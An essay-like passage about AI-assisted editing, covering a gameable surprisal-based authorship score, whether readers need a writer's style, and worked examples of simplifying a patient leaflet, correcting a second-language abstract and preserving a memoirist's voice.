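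Knowing where a text came from can also change how people edit it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), researchers edited abstracts for a hypothetical conference, some written by people and others by a language model. They made the most edits to human-written abstracts when they weren't told the source, and fewer when they knew a person had written the text. Other experts then decided which abstracts to accept, and the original source made no difference to their decisions. If editors hold back out of respect for a human author, an editor who wrongly assumes that a chatbot wrote a manuscript may remove more of the author's style.

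A publisher can't reliably settle the question by calculating how much of a text is human. One proposed score compares how surprising a text is to a language model with and without the prompt:

human contribution = 1 − (surprisal with the prompt / surprisal without it)

If the text has 100 units of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 0.6. The idea is that the final text is easier to predict from a person's full draft than from a title alone.

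Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, show how easily this fails. They gave models only a title and eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to copy into the article. The codes are almost impossible to guess without the prompt but almost certain to appear with it, so the human gets a great deal of credit for them. The same DeepSeek-V4-Flash articles averaged 85% human when the scoring model saw the whole prompt and 15% when it saw the prompt without the codes.

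Adding codes doesn't raise the score of a polished human draft, which is already high. But the score can't be used to tell whether the author wrote that draft or pasted it from another chatbot, because the record looks the same in both cases. Any method that uses only the record must therefore give both the same credit. Half credit is the safest choice, but it will be wrong by half either way. Evidence of how the author produced the text, such as earlier drafts, is therefore more useful to an editor than a score.

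### Whether readers need the writer's style

People read most texts for their content. Someone looking up a dose or a tax deadline wants familiar words in a familiar order, because unusual phrasing takes more effort to understand. Simplifying medical documents, for example, considerably improved patients' understanding. Uniform prose could also be fairer. Readers in Röttger and colleagues' study guessed people's education, income and native language from a single paragraph, and a caseworker who reads a hundred applications may do the same without noticing. If the applications sounded alike, the caseworker would have to pay more attention to what the applicants need.

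AI assistance made the writers seem more educated and richer rather than hiding their backgrounds. That helps only those who use it, at least until everyone does.

But style also gives readers information they often need. "Perhaps" shows doubt, a clumsy apology can show that someone found it hard to write, and a furious letter to the council about a closed library shows how much the library matters to the writer. In another of Röttger and colleagues' experiments, AI-written paragraphs changed readers' political opinions by 1.41 points more than human-written ones on a 100-point scale. The difference was 2.87 points where AI had changed readers' impressions a lot, and was not significant where it had changed them little. If a paragraph sounds more confident than its writer feels, readers who respond to that confidence are misled about the writer, even if every fact in the paragraph is right.

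Style can be useful evidence about a writer without being reliable in every case. A defender of uniform prose could object that it was never reliable, since swindlers can write warmly and politicians have long employed speechwriters. But most people who write to a friend or a local newspaper don't have a speechwriter. The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular document than in general, because much depends on whether its readers need to know anything about the person who wrote it.

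### A leaflet, an abstract and a memoir

The judgments about these three documents are also reasoning, not research findings, and the example sentences are invented.

A patient leaflet might contain the sentence "Discontinuation should not be abrupt unless clinically indicated." A simpler version would be "Do not suddenly stop taking this medicine unless your doctor tells you to." This is easier for patients to understand, especially those who know little about medicine or are reading in a second language. Losing the writer's voice matters little here, since patients don't need to know which pharmacist wrote the leaflet. It could matter more in advice from a fellow patient, whose manner may be part of the reassurance.

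Simplification therefore fits best, but a medical expert should compare every claim with the original. A model could shorten the sentence further by dropping "unless your doctor tells you to", and a patient might then keep taking the medicine after a doctor has told them to stop immediately.

A research abstract by a second-language author is a harder case, because polishing can change its claim. Suppose it reads, "We could not confirm that the drug reduces the pain." Correction removes the second "the". Polishing might produce "The drug does not reduce pain", which is shorter and more confident. But the author only failed to find an effect, while the polished sentence means that there is none.

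The author has the most to gain from correct English, since reviewers may otherwise reject the paper. Readers also gain if mistakes obscure the meaning. Some authors will be glad to lose the traces of their first language and others will not, so the choice should be theirs. Other researchers need the edited text to preserve the author's degree of certainty. Correcting the English and marking every change suits these needs best. Where a sentence is unclear, the model can prompt the author for the intended meaning before suggesting a new sentence. If the journal also wants a summary for the public, the author can have the abstract simplified separately and leave the original as it is.

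A memoirist might write, "My father he never said sorry, he fixed your bike." A model asked to improve this could return "My father never apologized, but he showed his remorse by repairing our bicycles." A few readers may appreciate the explanation, but most would have understood that fixing the bike was an apology, and they lose the small pleasure of working it out. Changing "your bike" to "our bicycles" also makes the narrator sound like an adult looking back instead of a child talking to other children.

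Readers of a memoir want to know what the author is like, so they lose out too when the author's style is lost. Even the extra "he" may be how the family talks, and only the author can decide whether it is a mistake. It is best for the model to correct only what the author recognises as a slip and to ask about the rest. If readers can't follow a chapter because they don't know that Uncle Ray is really a neighbour, the model can point that out, and the author can add a few words about Ray without changing the sentence about the bike.
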